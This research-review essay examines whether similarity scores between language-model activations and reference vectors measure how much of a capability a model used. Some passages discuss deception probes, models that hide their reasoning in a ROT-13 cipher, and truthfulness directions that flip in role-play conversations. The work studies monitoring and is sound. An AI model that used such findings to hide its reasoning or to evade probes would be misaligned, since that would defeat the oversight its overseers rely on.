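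They also used sparse autoencoders to measure how far the instructions moved the activations. The truthful and neutral prompts produced similar latents, while the deceptive prompt changed them sharply, mostly around layers 10 to 15 in Llama. So a change of wording can shift the activations a lot when it changes the task, but may hardly shift them otherwise.

A conversation can have the same effect without any instruction to lie. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B. They took yes-or-no questions, completed each one with both answers, and recorded the activation at the answer. Their margin is the factual answer's score minus the other answer's, summed over the questions. A shift that affects both answers equally cancels out, so it can't make the margin negative.

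When the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, the margin went from positive to negative. They then added opposite-day examples to the training data to find a direction that would work with or without the instruction. With this new direction, they replayed two conversations to the model. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end of each, the margin for questions on the conversation's topic was negative, while the margin for general science questions had stayed roughly the same. In the consciousness conversation, the baseline also shifted, with all the answers moving somewhat toward the non-factual side.

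This kind of failure is hard to catch because someone who checked the direction mid-conversation with general science questions would conclude that it still worked.

However, the model's answers changed too. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on chakra questions and from 86% to 36% on consciousness questions. The direction may have kept tracking the answers that suited the model's role, even as those answers stopped matching the facts. Lampinen and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was being played, but an openly fictional story changed it much less. Arithmetic scores would be ambiguous in the same way, because a model playing a character who guesses at sums might actually calculate less, and a lower score would then be correct. We need other evidence of use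 to tell a faulty score from a real change in use.

The tests covered only a few conversations. The effect isn't universal, since a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model showed little change, but it was stronger in the larger models, which makes it less likely that better models will have steadier directions.

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) computed the direction that would most raise the probability of words expressing a concept, starting from a given activation. They did this in different neutral contexts for 50 concepts and four models. For the same concept, directions from different contexts were nearly at right angles in early layers, and in most of the models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 even in later layers. A direction taken from one context and used in another kept at most about 40% of its alignment with the concept's words, and less than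 10% in early layers. The direction that promotes a concept may differ from the one that detects it, so these results don't rule out a detection direction that is stable across contexts. But they mean that the same movement along a reference vector can affect the output differently from one prompt to the next.

### Following the score from token to token

Changes of format can be surprisingly harmless. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) finetuned a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. They then asked it 50 questions, including one about the capital of the home state of the first American woman in space. To answer that question, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then her home state, California.

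Researchers built a vector for each intermediate concept from plain English by recording the activation at the end of a phrase like "Sally Ride" and subtracting activations for random words. They then computed the cosine between this vector and the activation at every token of the enciphered reasoning. The cosine peaked near mentions of the concept, where it was higher than for a random control. This gap was largest around layer 20 and shrank slowly in later layers.

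A vector from ordinary text can work on text that looks completely different. Fang and Marks connect a related result from the same model to earlier findings that the middle layers of multilingual models represent other languages in a form close to the dominant one, which gives some hope that a vector would also work on the word problem in French. They caution that their light finetuning may have preserved much of the original model's activation space, and that a cipher learned in some other way might be further from English. The trace also shows where a concept comes up. For arithmetic, we would want it to peak where the model calculates, even if the word "sum" appears elsewhere.

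### Turning a series into one number

A trace like this has one score per token, so measuring how much arithmetic went into an answer requires combining these scores, which is called pooling. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists the common methods, including the score at the last token, the mean over all tokens and the maximum. The last token's score reflects the model's state at that token, so if we stop just before the answer, it reflects the state when the model is about to answer. The mean is closer to the share of the text that involves arithmetic, and the maximum is the score at the token where arithmetic registers most strongly.

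Suppose tokens where the model calculates score 1, all other tokens score 0.05, and each answer ends with a sentence that needs no calculation.

| Answer | Last token | Mean | Maximum | Sum of scores above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, 10 of them calculating | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 | 9.5 |
| 20 tokens, 10 of them calculating | 0.05 | 0.53 | 1 | 9.5 |
| 200 tokens, 100 of them calculating | 0.05 | 0.53 | 1 | 95 |

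The long answer with one short calculation has a low mean score but a high maximum. None of the three common methods distinguishes the last two rows, even though one has ten times as much calculation. The sum distinguishes them and seems closest to what people mean by an amount, but it is very sensitive to the baseline. If we didn't subtract 0.05 from each token, the first answer would total 19.5 and the second 10.5, although they contain the same calculation.

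Length affects the maximum differently, because a longer text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each token had independent noise of 0.16, the size estimated earlier for random cross-talk, the maximum for a text with no arithmetic would be about 0.30 at 20 tokens and 0.55 at 2,000. Noise in neighbouring tokens is probably correlated, which would make the real effect smaller.

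Cosine similarity also depends on whether we average across tokens before or after computing it. Suppose two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 10), and the reference is (1, 0). Their cosines are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. If we average the activations first, we get (0.5, 5), whose cosine is only 0.10 because the longer activation dominates the average. Projections give the same result either way.

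Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, ran into both length problems when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Some of their test prompts hid the request in very long stretches of code, up to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of these long ones. Using the maximum of a running average cut the misses on long attacks to 1.7% but raised false alarms on harmless long prompts from 0.5% to 13.6%.

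High scores may also be more concentrated than the concept itself. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, compared tokens inside and outside labelled parts of images and texts. In one image collection, even at the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens inside a labelled region scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without the concept. The other 60% looked like background, so a mean would understate how much of the image the concept covers. Using only the highest-scoring tokens worked much better for detection. On text labelled for emotions, this had an F1 score of 0.45, against 0.28 for the mean and 0.21 for the last token. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.)

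Their explanation gives a reason to doubt that the maximum score measures an amount. They show mathematically that some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, can widen the gaps between high scores faster than the gaps between ordinary ones. A peak twice as high could therefore come from much less than twice as much of the concept.

Other comparisons of pooling methods differ on which is best. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the maximum did worse than the last token for truthfulness and sentiment in all three models, lowering AUROC by up to 0.10. They had fitted their vectors to last tokens, so the vectors may not have suited other positions. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token was best for environmental content and the maximum was best for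 social and governance content. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that averaging over the response performed best on unfamiliar data, although the last token did about as well on familiar data.

Detection accuracy is the wrong basis for choosing a measure of amount, because the maximum could detect arithmetic perfectly in all three answers in the table and still give them the same score.

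### Which layer to read

The direction of a concept also changes from layer to layer. Gangloff found that the vectors for a mathematical concept at neighbouring layers had a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90, and that the similarity decayed over about 10 or 11 layers. Vectors built from random selections of texts drifted just as much, so the drift is a property of the residual stream rather than of mathematical concepts. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports faster drift. The cosine between steering vectors for the same property was about 0.5 two layers apart and close to the level for random vectors eight layers apart, with one exception that stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers.

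The direction that represents arithmetic changes between layers, so a reference built at layer 14 would give a lower score at layer 22 even if the arithmetic were equally strong there. To avoid this, we can build a reference at each layer and compare activations only with the reference from their own layer. To get one number for several layers, we should average the scores rather than the vectors, because averaging vectors that point in different directions partly cancels them.

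The relations between concepts are much more stable. Gangloff computed the similarities between all pairs of concepts at one layer, and they agreed almost perfectly with those at another, at 0.98 to 0.99. Some of that agreement may come from using the same texts at every layer. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) proposes that a concept also stays stable across contexts, through the relations among its context-dependent representations. This suggests comparing an activation's arithmetic score with its scores for other capabilities at the same layer and in the same context. Such a comparison could give a steadier ranking, but it wouldn't provide a unit for measuring how much of a capability the model used.

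Detection accuracy is little help in choosing a layer. Sadeghi and Becker built new vectors at ten depths in each of three models. The AUROC for each concept varied by at most 0.04 from three-eighths of the way through the network onward. For truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.89 at one-eighth of the depth, 0.96 near the middle and 0.94 at seven-eighths.

These layers can do different work even if detection is equally good at all of them. In the word-problem experiments of Cheng and colleagues, Llama-3 8B selected an operation around layers 13 and 14 and began calculating at about layer 18. A vector from layer 14 could therefore separate word problems from recipes perfectly before the model had calculated anything. The residual stream also carries information forward, so high scores at ten layers in a row may come from one calculation whose result remains in the stream. Counting high-scoring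 layers therefore doesn't measure how much work the model did.

### Do varied examples solve the problem?

One possible remedy is to build the reference from many settings. The joint probe of Ying and colleagues supports this, since training on every dataset restored the performance that the single-dataset probes had lost. The activations already contained the information, but the narrower training sets had produced the wrong direction.

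But this corrected the problem only in settings that were in the training data. Lampinen and colleagues trained on opposite-day examples, and their direction still reversed in the conversations about consciousness and chakras. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

A general vector must also leave out some of what is specific to each setting. Suppose the direction of arithmetic in each setting is 0.6 times a shared part plus 0.8 times a part unique to that setting, where all the parts have length one and are at right angles to each other. The general vector is the average of these directions, rescaled to length one. The table shows the projection of one unit of arithmetic onto this vector for different numbers of settings.

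| Settings used to build the reference | Score in one of those settings | Score in a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Very many | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Variety in the examples makes scores more comparable across settings, but it lowers the signal in a familiar setting from 1.00 to 0.60 while random cross-talk stays the same size. The shared part could also be careful step-by-step work rather than arithmetic, if all the positive examples involve such work. To prevent this, each setting needs its own negative examples, with the same format and care but no calculation.

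A single deception probe similarly performs worse than probes chosen for each dataset. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with many different pairs of honest and deceptive prompts, then tested them on ten datasets. A standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, the best single probe averaged 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. On a dataset where prompts pressure the model to contradict facts it can otherwise state correctly, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, and a probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697.

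The advantage of matching is probably overstated, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the matched probes after seeing their test results. But their experiments on synthetic data suggest that similar gains are possible when the type of deception is known beforehand. They also found that the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 0.6% for the choice of tokens, though they compared only three layers.

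Matching the reference to the context would mean using separate arithmetic references for worksheets, contracts and role-play. Each would probably detect calculation better in its own setting than a general reference would. But each would also have its own zero and scale, so a score of 0.4 from the worksheet reference might not represent the same amount of arithmetic as a 0.4 from the contract reference.

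## Whether scores track degree or only presence

Even with the setting, layer and reference vector held fixed, a higher score can mean different things. A word problem that scores 0.6 might involve more arithmetic than one that scores 0.3, or it might just be a clearer example of arithmetic.

### Coverage, intensity and confidence

Studies of activations often run together three kinds of degree. Coverage is how much of a text concerns the concept. Intensity is how strong the concept is where it appears. Confidence is how sure the detector is that the concept is there at all. They can come apart, as in these product reviews:

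| Review | Coverage of anger | Intensity of anger | Confidence that anger is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine calm sentences and one furious one | Low | High | High |
| Ten mildly irritated sentences | High | Low | High |
| Ten sentences that may be sarcastic | All or nothing | Depends on the reading | Low |

A 50% probability of anger for the third review doesn't mean that the review is half angry.

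Confidence often rises along with the other two, so it is easy to mistake for them. Suppose a detector starts at even odds, and each irritated sentence independently triples the odds that the review is angry. One irritated sentence gives a probability of 75%, two give 90%, three give 96% and four give 99%. This probability ranks the reviews correctly by coverage, but the first irritated sentence adds 25 percentage points and the fourth adds fewer than three.

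*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* looks for environmental, social and governance (ESG) content in company reports and news. It interprets its similarity score both as how active a concept is in a sentence and as how confident the model is. One of its examples shows why the two interpretations need to be separated. A company's statement that it wants a business that is "economically, socially and environmentally conscious" scored as high on environmental content as sentences that are clearly about the environment, although human annotators had labelled it as not environmental. The score is reasonable as a measure of confidence that the environment comes up, but much too high as a measure of amount, because only one word in the sentence is relevant.

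### What yes-or-no labels leave open

Yes-or-no labels determine which side of a boundary each example should fall on, but not how far from it. Training therefore pushes faint and strong positive examples away from the boundary in the same way.

Suppose every training example has either none of a concept or the full amount. The table gives three hypothetical ways a model could represent the amounts in between, as readings along the probe's direction.

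| True degree | Even | Switch-like | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The training examples look the same in all three cases, so they produce the same probe with the same accuracy. Only examples between the extremes can show which column is right.

Correlations are little help in telling the columns apart. Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, is 1 in every column because the rankings agree completely. Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points are to a straight line, is still 0.95 for the switch-like column. It is 0.89 for the saturating column, even though the first quarter of the concept raises the reading there by 0.64 and the last quarter by 0.03.

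How well a logistic probe's score tracks degree also depends on whether it is reported as log-odds or as a probability. The probe first computes log-odds, w · a + b, and then converts them into a probability. Log-odds of 1, 2, 4 and 8 become probabilities of 0.73, 0.88, 0.98 and 0.9997, so the probability hardly distinguishes a strong example from a very strong one. Log-odds preserve the spacing of the activations along the probe's direction, but their scale depends on the length of w, which can be arbitrary. Doubling w and b turns log-odds of 2 into 4 and a probability of 0.88 into 0.98.

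The distance from the probe's boundary can still reflect degree, for example, when the model places intermediate examples in order between the extremes along the direction the probe found. Training on the extremes is then enough, though we need intermediate examples to check the order.

The other case is when the labels contain information about degree because people disagree about borderline examples. If 30% of annotators call a mildly irritated review angry and 90% call a furious one angry, a probe that fits those labels well will give the two reviews log-odds of about −0.8 and 2.2, so it learns something about intensity from yes-or-no answers. This requires many borderline examples and disagreement about them. In the ESG data, all three annotators agreed on 87% to 92% of the sentences, which leaves little disagreement to learn from.

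### Counting concept sentences

The ESG study includes a direct test of coverage. It uses four language models with 8 to 31 billion parameters and, for each of the three topics, 2,000 sentences with yes-or-no labels. It compares two scores. The concept-vector score is the cosine between the last token's activation and a vector from the Recursive Feature Machine, averaged over layers and the top five vectors. The other comes from a linear probe that combines readings from nearly every layer.

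The researchers joined sentences into ten-sentence paragraphs in which k sentences were about the topic. They made 30 paragraphs for each k from 0 to 10 and computed the Spearman correlation between score and k. The table shows the range of correlations across the twelve combinations of model and topic.

| Score | All paragraphs | Mixed paragraphs only (k from 1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the mean of all tokens | 0.82 to 0.93 | 0.76 to 0.91 |
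| Probe with the pooling that was best for detection | 0.61 to 0.89 | 0.50 to 0.83 |
| Average of five concept vectors | 0.41 to 0.83 | 0.15 to 0.79 |

Averaging would produce much of the pattern in the top row even if the model represented only whether the concept was present. Suppose every sentence about the concept scores 1 and every other sentence scores 0. A ten-sentence paragraph with k concept sentences then averages k/10, which rises in equal steps as k increases, even though each sentence's score records only presence or absence. The mean-pooled probe works much like this, because its log-odds are a linear function of the average activation.

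A detector that only judges whether each sentence shows the capability could also score well on this test. If it classified each sentence separately and was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, the number of sentences it flagged would have a correlation of about 0.97 with k, higher than any result in the table. So the test shows that a probe can measure coverage, but counting yes-or-no decisions might measure it better.

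Averaging also explains part of the probe's advantage over the concept vectors, which used only the last token. In five of the twelve combinations, the probe's best pooling for detection was also the last token. In those five, the probe tracked k better than the concept vectors in three and worse in two. The two methods also often used different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vector.

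Scores that detected a concept well did not always track its coverage. On environmental content, the averaged concept vectors from Gemma-4-31B separated positive from negative sentences almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.983, but had the lowest correlation with k of all, at 0.41. Among mixed paragraphs, the correlation fell to 0.15, so the score barely distinguished a paragraph with two environmental sentences from one with eight. Leaving out the pure paragraphs narrows the range of k, which lowers any correlation somewhat, but the mean-pooled probe's correlation on the same model and topic fell only from 0.93 to 0.91.

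The raw cosines are also a reason not to treat zero as the absence of a concept. They were typically a few hundredths or less. For governance in Qwen-3-8B, the strongest concept vector had an average cosine of −0.046 with the test sentences and a standard deviation of 0.007, so at least 97% of the sentences must have had a negative cosine, whatever the shape of the distribution. Yet about a quarter of the sentences concerned governance, and the vector detected them fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.863. Nearly all of the governance sentences therefore had negative cosines, though usually less negative than those of the other sentences.

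The study had no human ratings of how strongly a sentence concerns a topic, and it leaves comparing scores with such ratings to future work. Its paragraphs vary only in coverage, so they provide no evidence about whether scores track intensity.

### From extreme examples to the middle

Sentiment is a better test of intensity, because people can rate single sentences on a scale. In *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (2025), Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues used 6,300 sentences from Danish hymns, Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, Hemingway's prose and Sylvia Plath's poetry. At least two people had rated each sentence from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive). They computed a difference-of-means vector from 204 sentences with average ratings of 7 or more and 168 with ratings of 3 or less, then scored each sentence by its projection onto this vector.

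The vectors came from a sentence-embedding model, trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. It produces one vector per sentence and doesn't generate text, so its embeddings are not the activations of a language model generating text. But we would use the same procedure for arithmetic, and it builds the reference only from extremes.

The projection had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with the human ratings, against 0.60 for the best of the ready-made sentiment classifiers. The raters' correlation with one another was 0.63, which a score can exceed because the average of several raters is less noisy than any one of them. But on the English sentences alone, the two methods tied at 0.60. On a second collection of 8,870 sentences, the projection was slightly ahead overall, at 0.67 against 0.65, but the classifier did better on letters, blogs and essays.

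The 372 sentences used to build the vector were 40% of those with extreme ratings, so about 930 of the 6,300 sentences were extreme and about 85% had middling ratings. A score that sorted the whole corpus perfectly into negative, middling and positive, but did not track intensity within each group, could reach a correlation of about 0.6. The correlation among the middling sentences alone would be more informative about intensity, because those sentences were not used to build the vector.

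Lyngbaek and colleagues emphasise that their scores are continuous, while the classifier's outputs cluster at three values. Continuous scores are an advantage for tracing the mood of a novel, but the team's conversion of the classifier's output caused some of the clustering. The classifier gives probabilities for positive, neutral and negative. They used the highest probability as the score, with a minus sign for negative, and set the score to 0 when neutral was the most likely. The highest of three probabilities is always at least a third, so no sentence could score between 0 and 0.33. Subtracting the negative probability from the positive one would have filled this gap.

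The projections form a bell curve, as human ratings increasingly do when more people rate each sentence. This smooth shape isn't evidence of equal steps, because adding noise to three clusters also produces a smooth curve.

### Emotions and the dose of a drug

Researchers at Anthropic built vectors for 171 emotions in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this work in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They had the models write nine stories about each emotion without naming it, averaged the activations, and removed the directions along which activations on neutral texts varied most.

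Each emotion's position on the line along which the 171 vectors differed most was correlated with human ratings of how pleasant the emotion is. The best correlations were 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, close to the 0.81 that Anthropic's researchers had found in Claude. Each is the best value among 30 to 40 layers, and the correlation varied greatly between layers. It was near zero through the first half of Apertus, while in Gemma it was high in early layers and then collapsed.

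This shows that the models arrange different emotions roughly by pleasantness, but not that a score for one emotion rises with the amount of that emotion. Joy and grief can be at opposite ends of a line even if mild grief and overwhelming grief score the same.

The closest measure of intensity in these experiments is arousal (how agitated an emotion is), which replicated much less well. van der Ben and colleagues compared it with the second principal component of the vectors. With Gemma's stories, the correlation reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma, against 0.66 in Claude. With Apertus's stories, it never exceeded 0.21 in either model. Perhaps Gemma's stories vary more in intensity. A reference built from examples that hardly differ in intensity is unlikely to measure it.

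Varying the dose of a drug that a user reports taking gives a more direct test, because everything else in the prompt can stay the same. If an "afraid" score rises with the dose, it at least puts the doses in the right order. But it shouldn't rise by the same amount per tablet, because going from one tablet of a painkiller to two is normally harmless, while going from ten to twenty can be dangerous. A straight line would suggest that the score tracks the number in the prompt rather than the danger. We could test for this by putting the same numbers in a harmless prompt, such as one about how many grapes someone ate, and checking that the score stays flat.

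A text with a higher maximum score isn't necessarily more emotional, because the highest scores can fall on tokens that serve the structure of the text rather than express a concept. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found that 51.5% of emotion vectors' peaks in ordinary text fell on such tokens. The figure for random directions was 66%, so the emotion vectors did respond to content more than chance would predict.

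### Quantities with a known answer

We know the true spacing between physical quantities, unlike that between emotions. For example, 3 metres is as far from 2 metres as 9 is from 8. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) computed cosines between phrases such as "2 meters" and "7 meters" in 24 embedding models. If cosines reflect quantity, "2 meters" should be more similar to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters".

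The models got 68% of such comparisons right on average, and the best model got 75%. Guessing would get 50%. In two popular models, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", probably because 2.5 and 7.5 look alike. The same happened with kilograms, litres and seconds. In 19 of the 24 models, the cosine between two numbers was more closely related to how similar the numbers look as text than to how close they are in value. Newer and larger models were not clearly better.

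Opitz and Michail also tested whether the embeddings contain the right information but cosine similarity weights it poorly. They trained a linear regression on the absolute difference between two embeddings at each coordinate, which can give useful coordinates more weight. This raised the share of correct comparisons only from 67% to 68%, and they conclude that poor weighting isn't the explanation.

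That conclusion is too broad, because the regression result rules out a simple reweighting of coordinates but not a direction for quantity that a projection could recover. If quantity lies along the direction (1, 1), two phrases whose embeddings differ by (1, 1) have different quantities, while two that differ by (1, −1) have the same quantity. The absolute differences are (1, 1) in both cases, so the regression makes the same prediction for both pairs.

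A score for arithmetic compares a text with a reference vector rather than with another text, so the experiment doesn't show that such a score would fail. It does show that ordinary cosine similarity can put even simple quantities in the wrong order, and that digits can cause this. A word problem about 7.5 hours might resemble one about 2.5 hours for reasons unrelated to how much calculation either needs.

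### Ratings of answers and essays

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) studies language models as judges of other models' answers. One method trains a probe on the judge's activations for pairs of answers, with the better and worse answers as the two classes. Another asks the judge whether an answer is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. The baseline asks the judge for a rating from 1 to 10.

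The table shows results for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. The probe's scores are for the version trained on a public collection of preferences.

| Method | Picks the better of two answers | Pearson correlation with graded ratings | Spearman correlation with another model's ranking of 22 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 80% | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Probability of "yes" | 76% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 74% | 0.59 | 0.38 |

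The probe was best at putting answers in order and worst at matching graded ratings, as we would expect if its scores had roughly the right order but the wrong spacing. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that training on two classes pushes the probe's outputs toward the extremes, and they found that the "yes" probabilities also cluster near 0 and 1. The columns come from different collections of answers, though, so other differences between them may contribute to the gap.

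They point out that such scores can be shifted and stretched without changing their order, and say that this effectively solves the calibration problem. Shifting and stretching can correct scores that are too high or span too narrow a range, but it can't correct uneven spacing. For example, converting log-odds of 2, 4 and 6 into probabilities gives 0.881, 0.982 and 0.998. The first gap is now more than six times the second, and shifting and stretching the probabilities doesn't change that ratio. Converting them back into log-odds would restore the equal gaps.

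A more direct solution is to train on graded labels, as Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) did with school essays in *Activations as Features*. They gave language models each essay with an instruction to evaluate it, recorded the output of every attention head at the last token, and fitted a linear regression from each head's output to the human marks. They trained on essays answering seven questions and tested on essays answering an eighth, repeating this so that each question was held out once.

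With Qwen3-8B, the average agreement with human markers was 0.654 on quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Kappa penalises an error by its square, so missing by two marks counts four times as much as missing by one. It is therefore higher when the scores are spaced correctly, whereas a rank correlation measures only their order. The 0.654 is somewhat too high because, as Chi and colleagues acknowledge, they chose the best head by its results on the test essays.

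With graded labels, one unit of the score is one of the marker's marks. These units may be uneven, since an examiner's step from 2 to 3 may be bigger than the step from 3 to 4. A probe's units may also differ between questions, even for the same quality. The direction from low marks to high marks was similar across essay questions for some qualities, such as the use of language, with cosines consistently above 0.7, but it varied much more for others, including content.

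Graded data also don't guarantee that the middle grades affect the reference vector. To compare directions, Chi and colleagues subtracted the average activation for each lower mark from that for each higher mark and added up the results. For marks from 1 to 5, this simplifies to

4μ₅ + 2μ₄ − 2μ₂ − 4μ₁

where μ₅ is the average activation for essays with a mark of 5, and so on. Essays with a mark of 3 cancel out completely. They could lie anywhere in activation space without changing the direction, so we would still need to check that they score halfway between 1 and 5.

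### Scores used as switches

Most practical uses of similarity scores need only a yes-or-no answer, and researchers test the scores accordingly. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a large benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in two Gemma 2 models. For each of 500 concepts, a language model wrote texts that include the concept. The negative examples include texts that use a related word in a different sense. Each text has a yes-or-no label for whether it includes the concept.

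The difference of means had an average AUROC of 0.942, and a linear probe had 0.940. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so vocabulary alone was enough to tell most examples apart.

Wu and colleagues describe the score as how strongly a concept is present, but their benchmark doesn't test strength. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. They also rescale the scores separately for each concept, so the lowest-scoring text gets 0 and the highest gets 1. Suppose the raw scores run from 2 to 10 for arithmetic and from 2 to 3 for translation. A raw score of 3 then becomes 0.125 for arithmetic and 1 for translation. Adding one text with a raw arithmetic score of 18 would halve every other rescaled arithmetic score. Rescaling is harmless for detection, but it means we can't compare a rescaled 0.5 across concepts, or even across two collections of texts for the same concept.

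The paper describes pooling over tokens by the maximum in one place and by the mean in another. The choice may matter little for detecting whether a capability was used, but only the mean responds to the share of tokens that used it.

Conditional steering compares the activation with a condition vector, such as one for requests about weapons. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it adds a steering vector, such as one for refusal. With a threshold of 0.3, prompts that score 0.31 and 0.90 get the same steering, and a prompt that scores 0.29 gets none. The method can therefore work perfectly even if scores above the threshold are unrelated to how strongly the condition is present.

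Wu and colleagues introduce ReFT-r1, a method that treats the detection score more like a quantity. During training, it adds the concept's vector to the activations in proportion to the average of the highest detection scores in the text, so doubling that average doubles the amount added. ReFT-r1 was the best of their steering vectors, with an average steering score of 0.543 out of 2, compared with 0.239 for the difference of means, though prompting the model did better, at 0.894. The improvement over the difference of means may come from learning detection and steering together, so it isn't evidence that equal differences in detection score correspond to equal differences in how strongly the concept is present.

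### Which scales the results support

Rank correlations can establish at most an ordinal scale, because they ignore the size of the steps. To support an interval scale, a study has to compare the steps. In the ESG paragraphs, for example, it would check whether going from one concept sentence to two raises the average score as much as going from eight to nine.

| Evidence | What varied | Scale it supports |
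|---|---|---|
| ESG probe on the mean of all tokens | Coverage | Ordinal, and plausibly interval because averaging makes the steps even |
| ESG concept vectors | Coverage | Ordinal in some models and topics, barely so in others |
| Sentiment projection | Human ratings of sentiment | Ordinal, with a lot of noise |
| Emotion vectors in open models | Pleasantness of different emotions | Ordinal between emotions, with no evidence about amounts of one emotion |
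| Cosines between physical quantities | Length, mass, volume and time | Weakly ordinal |
| Probes for answer quality | Quality of the answer | Ordinal |
| Probes for essay marks | Human marks | Interval at best, if the marks themselves have equal steps |
| *AXBENCH* | Presence of a concept | Order between two classes only |
| Conditional steering | Presence of a condition | Nominal |

None of the results supports a ratio scale, so none justifies saying that a model used "twice as much" of a capability. The mean-pooled ESG probe comes closest, but its zero point depends on the training sentences.

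The studies also grade texts rather than the work a model does on them. An equivalent test for arithmetic would use problems that take one to eight steps but match in length, vocabulary and the size of the numbers. If the score rose with the number of steps, it would track something about how much calculation a problem calls for, but the model might still have reached its answer another way.

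## Whether a detected capability was actually used

A high score on a word problem invites a short argument:

1. The activation resembles the reference vector.
2. The reference vector marks arithmetic.
3. So the answer depended on arithmetic.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because only the conclusion is a causal claim. The argument also needs a third premise, that changing the part of the activation that resembles the reference would have changed the answer. This premise can be false even if the detector is perfectly accurate.

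A model may compute something that its answer does not depend on. Suppose a prompt contains an invoice and a question about who sent it. The model may add up the items while processing the invoice, since a total often comes next, and its activations would then show real arithmetic. But the answer is the name of a company, and it would be the same if the sum were wrong.

A model may also prepare for a task it never carries out. If a user writes "Work out 47 × 38. Actually, don't bother, just wish me luck", the activations at the end of the first sentence may closely resemble those before a real calculation.

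The topic may also cause both the score and the answer. On a page of exam questions, the subject alone can raise the arithmetic score and make numbers more likely in the output. The two would then be correlated across thousands of pages, even if neither affected the other.

### Needed capabilities and forbidden concepts

Activations can show what a request calls for before the model has written anything. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the activation at the last token of a prompt to predict whether the user's request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic or comparison, and whether it asks for a change in the world, such as booking a flight. On 920 test requests, the probes for four models got all three predictions right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time. When the researchers asked the models the same three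 questions in a prompt with four worked examples, the models answered all three correctly only 54% to 69% of the time.

This comparison favours the probes because they were trained on 1,600 labelled requests. Much of the information is also in the wording, since classifiers given only the text scored 83% to 86%. On separate requests with misleading wording, the probes fell to between 58% and 62% and the text classifiers fell below 39%, so the activations contain some information beyond the obvious cues in the wording.

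The question about processing is close to asking whether a request needs arithmetic. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer for answering it was layer 7 of 32. A high score there is evidence about the request, and the model could still calculate, guess, refuse or call a calculator. Choo and colleagues point out that showing the model used the capability would require changing the representations and checking what the model then does with its tools. They leave this to future work.

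The difference between detection and expression is even clearer when a model is told to avoid a concept. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) tested 17 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B and trained probes to detect each one. For example, the model was asked to describe an arctic environment. Some prompts also told it to include a white bear, and others told it not to mention one.

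With activations averaged over all tokens, the mean probe score at layer 1 was 0.16 when the prompt left the concept out, 0.76 when it asked for the concept and 0.79 when it forbade it. In general, forbidden concepts scored somewhat lower than requested ones but far higher than absent ones. They scored high partly because the prompt contained the forbidden words, but a ban that only described the concept, as a large white mammal living in arctic regions, still scored 0.66.

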